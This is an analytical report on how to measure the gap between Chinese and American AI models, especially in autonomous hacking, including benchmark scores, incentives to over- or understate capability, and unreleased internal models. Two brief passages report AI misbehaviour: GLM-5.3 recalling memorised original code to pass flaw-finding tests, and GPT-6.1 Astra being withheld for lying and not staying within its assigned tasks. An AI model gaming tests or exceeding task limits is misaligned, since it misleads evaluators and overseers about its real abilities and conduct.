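|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench flaws that gave full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs, and gives credit for each stage on the way to a working attack. CAISI and UK AISI had switched off the American models' filters. Kimi K3 attempted every attack despite its safeguards, so refusals cannot explain its lower score.

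Shen (2026) pointed out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the agencies did not name the American models, which makes the 76.2% hard to check. In its GLM-5.2 report two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored the best American model, Mythos Preview, at 57.2% on the same benchmark. The unnamed models may be newer and stronger, or the set-up may have changed. GLM-5.2's score also rose slightly between the two reports, from 21.4% to 24.4%.

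Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the range in one of its ten attempts. That success settles whether it can attack a small, weakly defended network on its own, but ten attempts say little about how often it would succeed. The lower end of the 95% interval is the success rate *p* at which one or more successes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.3%

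At the upper end, one success or none would happen only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> + 10*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>9</sup> = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 45%

The best American model succeeded in seven attempts out of ten, and the same method gives it an interval of 35% to 93%. Although the two intervals overlap, a split as uneven as one success against seven would happen only about 2% of the time if the models had the same success rate. The average number of steps completed uses more of the data than a count of complete successes, and it favours the American models by a wide margin. These results don't show how either model would do against a real company, because the range has no defenders and its builders put in a route for the attacker to find.

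### Later models

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did much better on general benchmarks than on hacking. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the copied data would have included few answers to them. If this explanation is right, K3's weakness came from gaps in its training data, which Moonshot could fill.

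Moonshot seems to have improved its models' performance on security tasks within three months. kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test of recently discovered flaws in Linux and other software, while the new Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 90.5%. Moonshot credited the improvement to security material in the training data and practice tasks. It left this material out of the training for the open-weight version, which solved 81.0%, because it thinks open models should not add to attackers' abilities.

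The percentages are exactly what 7, 19 and 17 successes out of 21 would give, so the test may be very small, and two tasks could account for the whole difference between the versions. It matters more to B that the weights on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page at the sharing site Hugging Face belong to a model that Moonshot deliberately weakened at hacking, the skill that A and B agreed to limit. A tester with full white-box access to those weights would still not be measuring Moonshot's best model at hacking.

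Neither government appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro by early December 2026. UK AISI had promised to test Kimi K3 in the same way as the other open models once its weights were released. Moonshot has released them, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, but AISI does not appear to have retested the model. The public estimate for K3 is still based on one exploit benchmark and ten runs on the range.

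Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that NIST had identified it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The committee concluded that Washington could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cyber security. The committee's main comparison came from Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance.

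Other testers ranked the same model very differently:

- The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. Leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 such scenarios in separate evaluations, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*.
- The Israeli firm A Security tested how well models find flaws in web applications that it had generated for the purpose, so no model could have seen them in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% and GLM-5.3 found 86%, as good as or better than five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* notes that the firm ran the models inside its own system of four cooperating agents.

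Irregular also looked at how GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had recalled the original code from memory, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Comparing the original code with the altered version reveals the flaw. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, and Irregular had seen closed models do it too. A new test question built from old material may therefore still be contaminated.

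In December 2026, UK AISI reported that two newer American models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a hardened simulated network called Zero Energy in every run they completed. The network had no planned attack route, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). UK AISI plans to test other companies' models on it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Testing a Chinese model on Zero Energy would show whether the lag in hacking has shrunk since July or whether The Last Ones has become too easy to reveal it.

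### Objections to the government tests

Outsiders cannot check PortBench results or see whether the tasks happen to suit American models, because CAISI keeps the tasks private. CAISI has promised a detailed description, but publishing the tasks themselves would let developers train on them. The best check so far is whether separate tests agree. UK AISI wrote its own hacking tasks, and both agencies put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, although they are close partners and neither is neutral.

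Fixing the list of benchmarks in advance stops CAISI from choosing them after seeing the results, but it does not make the list fair. Each subject had equal weight, so one set of abstract puzzles, on which V4 Pro trailed badly, counted as much as three mathematics contests combined, on which it did well. The results for GLM-5.2 two months later included no abstract puzzles, so some of the apparent progress from V4 Pro's eight-month lag to GLM-5.2's six-month lag may be due to the change in tests. On the eight benchmarks that the two assessments share, GLM-5.2 beat V4 Pro by 7 points in hacking but by about 2 points at most on any other, and it did slightly worse on PortBench and PUMaC.

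Critics also object to the token limits. *deepseek v4 thinks different*, an independent test of hacking ability, argues that cost, not an arbitrary number of tokens, limits most real users. By UK AISI's own figures, a run of 100 million tokens on its range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could buy about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. If a model had a 10% chance of success each time, 71 attempts would almost guarantee a break-in. Extra attempts would not help with a step that the model can never complete, and V4 Pro usually stalled early. UK AISI also repeated its short tasks with 50 million tokens each, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

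In the independent test, V4 Pro and GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, achieved more together than either did alone. CAISI and UK AISI test one model at a time, but a state's cyber service could combine several, so testing each one separately would understate what the state can do.

It is reasonable to suspect bias when an American agency reports that American companies are ahead. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the first assessment as proof that "American AI dominates". In it, CAISI reported that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, for similar performance. Cybernews pointed out that V3.1 is very large and GPT-5-mini is small. CAISI responded that the two performed about equally well, which is the sensible basis for comparing costs.

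CAISI applied the same rule in May 2026 and found that V4 Pro was cheaper than the American GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Two months later it called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. An agency that only wanted to flatter American companies would have had no reason to publish either finding. Bias could still enter through elicitation, since UK AISI says it made no special effort to optimise its set-up for open-weight models and probably underestimated them slightly.

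### Other estimates of the gap

Private analysts disagree more widely. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind. Tighter chip controls and defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months, according to the article.

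The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says China is 3 to 12 months behind. It also wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to a translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). The fastest government assessment so far, of Kimi K3, took a week and covered only hacking. CAISI took three weeks to assess GLM-5.2, and NIST (2026) published the assessment nine days later.

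Others think the gap has almost closed. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence says China appears to be erasing the American lead this year, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 3% in October, down from 9% in May, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

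| Source of the estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3–6 months |
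| Center for a New American Security, 2026 | Chinese and American models | 3–12 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | Best scores on LiveBench | 3% |
| Artificial Analysis, October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 | 3 points (55 and 58) |
| Artificial Analysis, later in 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | 18 points (47 and 65) |

Converting a difference in scores into months requires knowing how fast scores rise. Bloomberg's 3% difference comes from LiveBench, a general benchmark on which Anthropic's best model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's scored 81.1. Scores bunch together near the top of a test, as they did on CAISI's mathematics contests. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese, so the small difference also depends on one strong Chinese release.

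Estimates also depend on when models are released. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index in July and ninth by September, although the model had not changed. The gap is smallest when a strong Chinese model is released, which is when governments usually test, and it grows until the next one. The choice of tests matters too. When Artificial Analysis revised its methods in the autumn, K3.1 Pro fell from 55 points to 47.

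The hacking estimates of four to seven months are the most useful for A and B's agreement, because they concern the right skill and two agencies reached them with different tasks. They date from July, before GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro were released. For export controls, a government would do better to repeat one fixed set of tests over several years than to compare published figures whose methods differ.

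### Chinese measurements of American models

Chinese developers measure American models when they compare their own products with them, as DeepSeek did in its report on V4 Pro and Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro made things up in 8.3% of cases on an in-house stress test, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Astra. K3.1 Pro also scored below both Astra and Opus 5.5 on a computer-aided design test when all three could use tools. These admissions are more credible than a claim to be ahead, for the same reason that B would believe A if A declared a high score.

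On hacking, however, kv.by's summary of Moonshot's results compares K3.1 Pro only with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both Chinese. Moonshot may not have tried to include American models. If it had, it would probably have run into the filters on ordinary customer accounts.

The most detailed public figures for what American models can do without those filters come from CAISI, which had to test those models to show how far behind the Chinese ones were. CAISI reported in its GLM-5.2 evaluation that Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench and solved 65.6% of CAISI's own hacking challenges. To use these figures, Beijing would have to trust a rival government's agency, because it could not repeat the tests. The Chinese editors who republished the Washington think tank's report warned readers that it reflected American reasoning and did not represent objective fact.

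## Why states and developers overstate or understate capability

Almost everyone who publishes a figure for a model's capability has a stake in how others interpret it. DeepSeek sells access to the models it evaluates, and CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to lead. When a state makes a claim about its own model, a rival therefore has to judge whether that state would want to overstate or understate the model's capability, and how far from the truth it would risk going.

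### A model of misstatement

Let *L* be the true level of A's model, in points on an agreed test, and *D* the level A announces. The misstatement is *x* = *D* − *L*, which is positive if A overstates and negative if A understates. Let *s* be A's net gain for each extra point that its audiences believe. The audiences pull in different directions:

| Audience | Gain from overstating | Gain from understating |
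|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Deterrence, concessions | Surprise, no arms race |
| Investors | More money | Little |
| Customers | More sales | Little |
| Regulators | Support as a national champion | Staying below a threshold, avoiding export controls |
| Treaty partners | A higher price for accepting limits | Appearing to comply |

A pays if someone exposes the misstatement. Suppose the chance of exposure is *h*|*x*| and the price of exposure is *K*|*x*|, so that a bigger misstatement is both likelier to come out and more damaging. A's expected gain is

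*V* = *sx* − *hKx*<sup>2</sup>

It peaks where its slope, *s* − 2*hKx*, is zero:

*x*<sub>best</sub> = *s* / (2*hK*)

The sign of *s*, the net gain per point of overstatement, determines whether A overstates or understates, while the chance of exposure *h* and the penalty *K* affect only by how much. Suppose A is a company that gains 5 per point from investors and customers and loses 1 per point to regulators, so *s* = 4. If *h* is 0.01 and *K* is 10, A does best to overstate by 20 points. Publishing the weights would let outsiders rerun the test, which might raise *h* to 0.05 and cut the best overstatement to 4 points. If A instead keeps the weights closed and its government signs a treaty that adds a loss of 6 per point, *s* falls to −2 and A does best to understate by 10 points.

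In practice, *h* also depends on whether the claim overstates or understates capability. A test can prove an ability but not an inability, so understating is the safer lie while the model stays closed. Once outsiders have the weights, they can refute a claim of inability with a single success, whereas a developer who overstated can still blame a failed test on the tester's scaffold.

### When talk is free

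If A loses nothing by being exposed, the formula sets no limit on the misstatement. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon worked out what a listener should believe in that case. He wanted to explain why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. Part of his answer is that leaders have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and gain by misrepresenting it. In his model, one state decides how much to demand from another, which can first announce what it would fight for. If a false announcement carries no penalty, the second state will say whatever leads to the smallest demand, so the first state learns nothing from it and the risk of war stays the same.

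Fearon explains why a state might lie about its strength in either direction. It may exaggerate to deter challenges or win concessions, as the Soviet Union did during the American scare over a "missile gap". It may also hide its strength to protect a first strike or to avoid looking like the aggressor. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that such incentives are necessary for war but not sufficient.

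Costs make statements more informative. If B knew *s*, *h* and *K*, it could calculate that A overstates by 20 points and subtract them from A's figure. A would still have to exaggerate, because B would subtract 20 points from an honest figure too. B's main difficulty is that it may not know which audience matters most to A. In the example, the same company might overstate by 20 points or understate by 10, which leaves B with a 30-point range for the company's true capability.

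Fearon's remedy is a costly signal, one that a weaker or less determined state would not want to send. His examples include mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public commitments that would embarrass a leader who broke them.

### Reasons to overstate

Moonshot had several audiences to impress when it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *On Kimi K3*, a blog post by thezvi, cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot told investors after the launch that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months. The city government also shared in the prestige, and its *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) describes the model as close to the world's leading closed ones. Moonshot could also win foreign customers. The Los Angeles Times' *China’s AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a ‘death zone’* quotes a consultant who expected the Chinese releases to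 give Xi Jinping "more cards to play" on his visit to Washington.

Developers can overstate a model's capability without publishing a false number. DeepSeek's report on V4 Pro, for example, left out the three benchmarks on which CAISI found the model furthest behind. An accurate figure can also mislead if readers misunderstand what it covers.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that training the model cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data.

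DeepSeek's narrow claim about training V3 holds up fairly well. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general scaling formulas to V3 and gets about 2.5 million GPU-hours. That estimate relies partly on DeepSeek's reported figures, because outsiders can count the model's weights but not the tokens it trained on. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion tokens, close to the 13.4 trillion that a standard rule of thumb suggests for a model of that size. The dollar figure is less solid, since the paper assumes a lower price for computing and gets a cost of $2.9 million.

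Experiments can add a lot to the compute total. *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a search for the best learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. For one stage of post-training, the developers tried four values, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, using about 37,000 chip-hours in total. DeepSeek's figure includes 5,000 chip-hours for all of V3's post-training.

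B can use DeepSeek's figure to estimate the compute of one training run, but not to work out what China needs to spend to stay competitive or to conclude that chip controls hardly matter. DeepSeek also didn't face the usual conflict between audiences. A low cost makes a company look efficient to investors and customers and harmless to officials who enforce export controls, so nobody in its audience rewarded DeepSeek for stressing its other costs.

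### Paid praise

A developer can also pay other people to praise its model, which does the developer less harm if the claims are exposed as false, because it did not make them itself. Franzen reports that when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the model became the subject of an alleged paid-influencer scandal on the social network X. The allegation is unproven.

Even if it is true, it would cast more doubt on users' praise than on the test results. Artificial Analysis measured 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, slightly more than the 65.7% Moonshot claimed. Moonshot also published a scientific computing test on which its model scored 38.1, against 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra.

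American companies have faced similar accusations. In a dispute over undisclosed promotion of the AI search company Perplexity, PiunikaWeb (2026) reports a claim that one organiser coordinated about 150 large X accounts at $500 to $2,000 a post. At those prices, one post from every account would cost between $75,000 and $300,000, which is little for a company seeking billions from investors. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says that more than 80 American influencers were probably paid to post in favour of the AI industry, some of whom backed chip sales to China. Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China* notes that nothing conclusively links Nvidia to the campaigns. B should therefore give little weight to how many people call a model impressive.

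### "Too dangerous to release"

American developers sometimes overstate their models' capabilities and sometimes warn about real ones, and it can be hard to tell which they are doing. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability, but let a limited group of organisations use it to look for security flaws. It released a public version with more safeguards in June, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

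Anthropic's decision was a credible warning because the company gave up sales and because UK AISI's tests confirmed the claim about hacking. But calling a model dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to sell shares to the public and hope for valuations of at least $1 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities by early May, so Anthropic was the only developer with such a model for just a short time.

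By Fearon's standard, withholding a model is a weaker signal of capability than it looks, because a company with a poor model loses fewer sales by keeping it back than a company with a good one. Outside tests were better evidence for the claim about Mythos. They confirmed what the model could do, but not that releasing it would have caused serious harm, which also depends on safeguards and how quickly defenders repair their software.

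### Reasons to understate

Hacking ability gives a state a special reason for secrecy. If state A announces that its model can exploit a certain class of flaws, state B will start repairing them, and A's advantage will shrink. Boasting can also provoke the rival. *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*, published by the Chinese news site Guancha in August 2026, described American alarm over Chinese models as "something close to panic" and mentioned reports that Washington had considered banning them.

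Companies may also play down what went into a model. Fortune (2026) noted shortly after K3's release that Moonshot had not said what hardware it had used. A company that had used restricted chips would keep quiet, but so might one protecting its methods. China's Commerce Ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The denial counters the case for sanctions and presents the models' abilities as China's own work.

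Admissions of weakness need the same scrutiny as claims of strength. According to a podcast summary by Stellar Moments, Jie Tang, the founder of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), told a meeting of Chinese AI leaders that the gap with the United States might be widening, and that publishing good scores for open models let Chinese companies "make ourselves feel good". The admission is credible if Tang was thinking of customers, whom it could drive away, but less so if he was thinking of officials, who could respond with money and chips.

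The public record contains many more examples of overstatement, but that is partly because a successful understatement never comes to light.

### Observers with something to gain

Officials who report on a rival also have audiences to consider. After CAISI's first assessment of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", Tom's Hardware reported. DeepSeek lagged in the hacking and programming tests, but a model that lags is not necessarily dangerous to use. CAISI's separate findings about DeepSeek's security weaknesses better supported his warning.

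Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the White House, called Kimi K3 "concerning", pointed to its first place in a ranking of web-design coding, and blamed American efforts to regulate AI. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 was far behind in hacking. Both results can be right, because they concern different skills. CAISI based its overall hacking rating for K3 on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the rating could not show that American AI is ahead in general, any more than the coding ranking could show that China had caught up.

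Governments can also give a false impression by choosing what to publish, even if each published figure is accurate. According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing, partly because it had shown how Chinese models compared with American ones. CAISI did publish results on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. But Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in August that it had stopped reporting on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models.

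Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues in the newsletter ChinaTalk that perceived threats shape American views of the race with China more than benchmarks do. Evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or winning. When Qian asked people there how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks other supposed advantages add to the fear, and that people mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for abilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and the more important shortage is of advanced chips. Talent is another supposed advantage, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

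Others regard the lead as less secure. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, calls the gap "narrow and fragile", according to The Korea Times. The analyst Poe Zhao, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, thinks a run of strong models from several companies shows that China has a repeatable way of producing them. Qian would reply that K3 was no surprise, since thezvi notes that it fell exactly on the Chinese trend line in Epoch AI's index. But thezvi also guessed that K3 was about six months behind, and thought that each month now brings more progress than before. A government can therefore accept the measurements and still worry, if it believes that six months could be decisive or that China has better models it has not released.

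### Weighing a statement

B can weigh a statement by comparing how likely A would be to make it if it were true and if it were false:

odds after = odds before × *P*(statement | true) / *P*(statement | false)

Suppose state B thinks state A's model is equally likely to be above or below the treaty limit. If A is complying, it might say so 99% of the time, but a violator might make the same declaration 90% of the time. The declaration therefore raises B's confidence that A is complying only from 50% to 52%. If A instead declares that its model is above the limit, which a violator might do 10% of the time and a complying state 1%, B should be 91% sure that this is true.

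B should therefore heavily discount statements that serve the speaker and give credit to those that damage the speaker, once it has worked out which audience the speaker had in mind. Taking on a burden to support a claim adds credibility only if a liar would find that burden harder to bear. Claims that others can reproduce are the most useful, because the prospect of a rerun raises *h* before anyone reruns the test. When Moonshot promised to publish K3.1 Pro's weights, it opened its scores to that kind of check, except for the hacking scores, because it weakened the hacking ability of the version meant for release.

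A statement may be true even when the state making it has reason to exaggerate. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. German leaders knew that Russia had reason to bluff, and their foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon uses the episode to show how hard it is for a state to convince others that its warning is true.

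## Models that are never released

An accurate statement about a released model does not cover any better model that A has not released. CAISI and UK AISI have measured China's public frontier, the best performance among the Chinese models that outsiders can use or download. B's planners also need to know about the internal frontier, the best performance of any model that A's companies or government can use.

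*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Internal versions often have fewer safeguards, and a company may give them access to its code and computers. Developers can also change an internal system continuously, because no customer depends on a stable version. If A let B's inspectors test such a system, A's engineers might alter it the following week.

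*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the testing organisation Apollo Research, predicted that companies would use the most advanced future systems internally before anyone outside could. Several American companies have since done this.

### American models that outsiders could not test

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely late in its development, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026). Beijing knew roughly how good the restricted model was because Anthropic published detailed benchmark results, but Chinese testers could not run the model to check those results.

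On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, reports that OpenAI said its internal model had shown a "step change" in performance by 1 September. OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra that same week, so a foreign tester who bought access would have been measuring OpenAI's second-best model for mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model that it had still not released.

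OpenAI also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. OpenAI held the model back in late September because it did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). For about seven weeks, OpenAI's best public model was therefore probably weaker than one it had already built. The fault that stopped the release might also matter less to a cyber service than to an office customer.

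These cases are public because the companies announced them or the press found out. Others may have stayed secret, so the list shows that hidden models exist but not how many there are.

### Chinese companies hold back more

No comparable Chinese case seems to have come to light, but Chinese companies have become less open. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, as Moonshot had done with the downloadable K3.1 Pro.

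Closed Chinese models make the published comparisons harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking in October, but that figure doesn't measure how far China lags if the best Chinese model is closed. A foreign tester may still be able to query Alibaba's closed model as a customer.

DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December that sets conditions for releasing its most capable models. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that the company will separately assess the risks of cyber attacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Before publishing a model's weights, DeepSeek will test the model with its online filters switched off. Permission to offer a model online will not by itself allow the company to release it for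 download. DeepSeek has not said that it will keep any particular model closed.

The Chinese government may also impose limits. Ding and Anderson report that in October the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The same draft could restrict overseas use of "world-leading" language models. If it becomes law, American testers could lose access to the Chinese models they most want to measure.

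A secret state or military project would be harder to find than a model held back by a company. Matt Sheehan, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the American suspicion to the Los Angeles Times as "an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The newspaper reported that most insiders take Beijing's focus on practical applications at face value. Sheehan also pointed out that Chinese companies have far less money than American ones. A state could fund a secret project itself, but it would still need the advanced chips and experienced engineers that companies also need.

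ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July 2026, describes three fictional scenarios for how Beijing might handle a model as strong as Mythos. It could allow an ordinary release, limit the model to ministries and trusted companies at first, or keep it inside laboratories and ministries so that outsiders hear only rumours. No test that an American agency has run so far would work in the third scenario.

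### From the public lag to the internal gap

The public lag *P* is the time between the release of an American model and the release of a Chinese model that matches it. Let *d*<sub>US</sub> be the time the American company had its model before releasing it, and *d*<sub>CN</sub> the same delay for the Chinese company. The Americans reached this level *d*<sub>US</sub> months before their release and the Chinese *d*<sub>CN</sub> months before theirs. The internal gap *I* is therefore

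*I* = *P* + *d*<sub>US</sub> − *d*<sub>CN</sub>

CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro gives a public lag of eight months, and its hacking estimate for GLM-5.2 gives four. Different delays produce very different gaps:

| Public lag (months) | American delay | Chinese delay | Internal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | −1 |

If American companies hold their models for three to six months before release and Chinese companies for no more than two, an eight-month public lag means an internal gap of 9 to 14 months. If the Chinese companies delay release instead, the gap shrinks to three months. In the last row, China is a month ahead internally, although every public test would show it four months behind.

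There is little published evidence about the delays before release. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary updated in 2026, Pistillo (2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. He also cites signs that OpenAI and Anthropic used GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 internally before their release, but does not say for how long. OpenAI's mathematical model had been in use for at least five weeks when the manuscripts came out. American delays of one to six months are therefore plausible, and they are unlikely to be the same for every company.

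There is even less evidence of how long Chinese companies have their models before releasing them. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights eleven days after offering the model online, which suggests that it was in a hurry, but it has not said how long it had K3 before the online release.

Incentives suggest longer release delays in America than in China. A company with the best model risks losing its lead when rivals distil it, while a company that is catching up needs customers and attention. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. The researchers also mentioned commercial pressure to release, and the sample is too small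 to settle the question. If China adopts its draft export rules, Chinese delays could grow too.

Uncertainty about the delays is much larger than uncertainty in the tests. UK AISI estimates the gap in hacking at four to seven months. With an American delay of one to six months and a Chinese delay of zero to six, the internal gap could be from −1 to 13 months. The range widens from three months to fourteen even if the tests are accurate. If a state never releases its best model, the delay has no end and the formula gives no answer.

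The importance of a gap in months also depends on how fast AI is progressing. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* observes that two months of advance knowledge would be worth much more if AI progress sped up. Stronger internal models could cause that speed-up by helping their developers build the next ones.

### Signs of a hidden model

Published results are the clearest sign of an unreleased model's capabilities, because rivals can check them without access to the model. OpenAI released many of its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step, so a mathematician in Beijing can confirm that they are correct. But the proofs do not show how much work or human help went into them.

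The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and that nearly every published result came from one agent answering one prompt. If each of the 372 groups settled a different problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems. But OpenAI did not publish its prompts, and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat its claims about single attempts as unverified until others can run the model.

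Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on the fluid problem with a colleague at Anthropic and put his drafts into OpenAI's Codex. Willison quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but that the company did not answer when he asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions. If it had, the proof would be weaker evidence of the model's own ability. In any case, unlike a company that publishes theorems to win prestige, a cyber service has no reason to publish its exploits.

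Patents and job advertisements are weaker evidence. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, which is longer than the largest gap in the table. Advertisements for security researchers or chip engineers show what an organisation wants to do and roughly what it can spend, but not whether it has succeeded.

Data centres are hard to hide completely, but observing them from outside shows little about the models inside. Suppose B estimates that A's largest site could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP every three months, and A releases one such model a year. The other three quarters of the site's capacity could have gone to unreleased models, or entirely to experiments and customers' requests. Scher and Thiergart think an inspector probably couldn't tell from power consumption alone what chips are doing if a state wanted to disguise it. They also warn that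 a state could spread a run over many smaller sites, and recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret buildings. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

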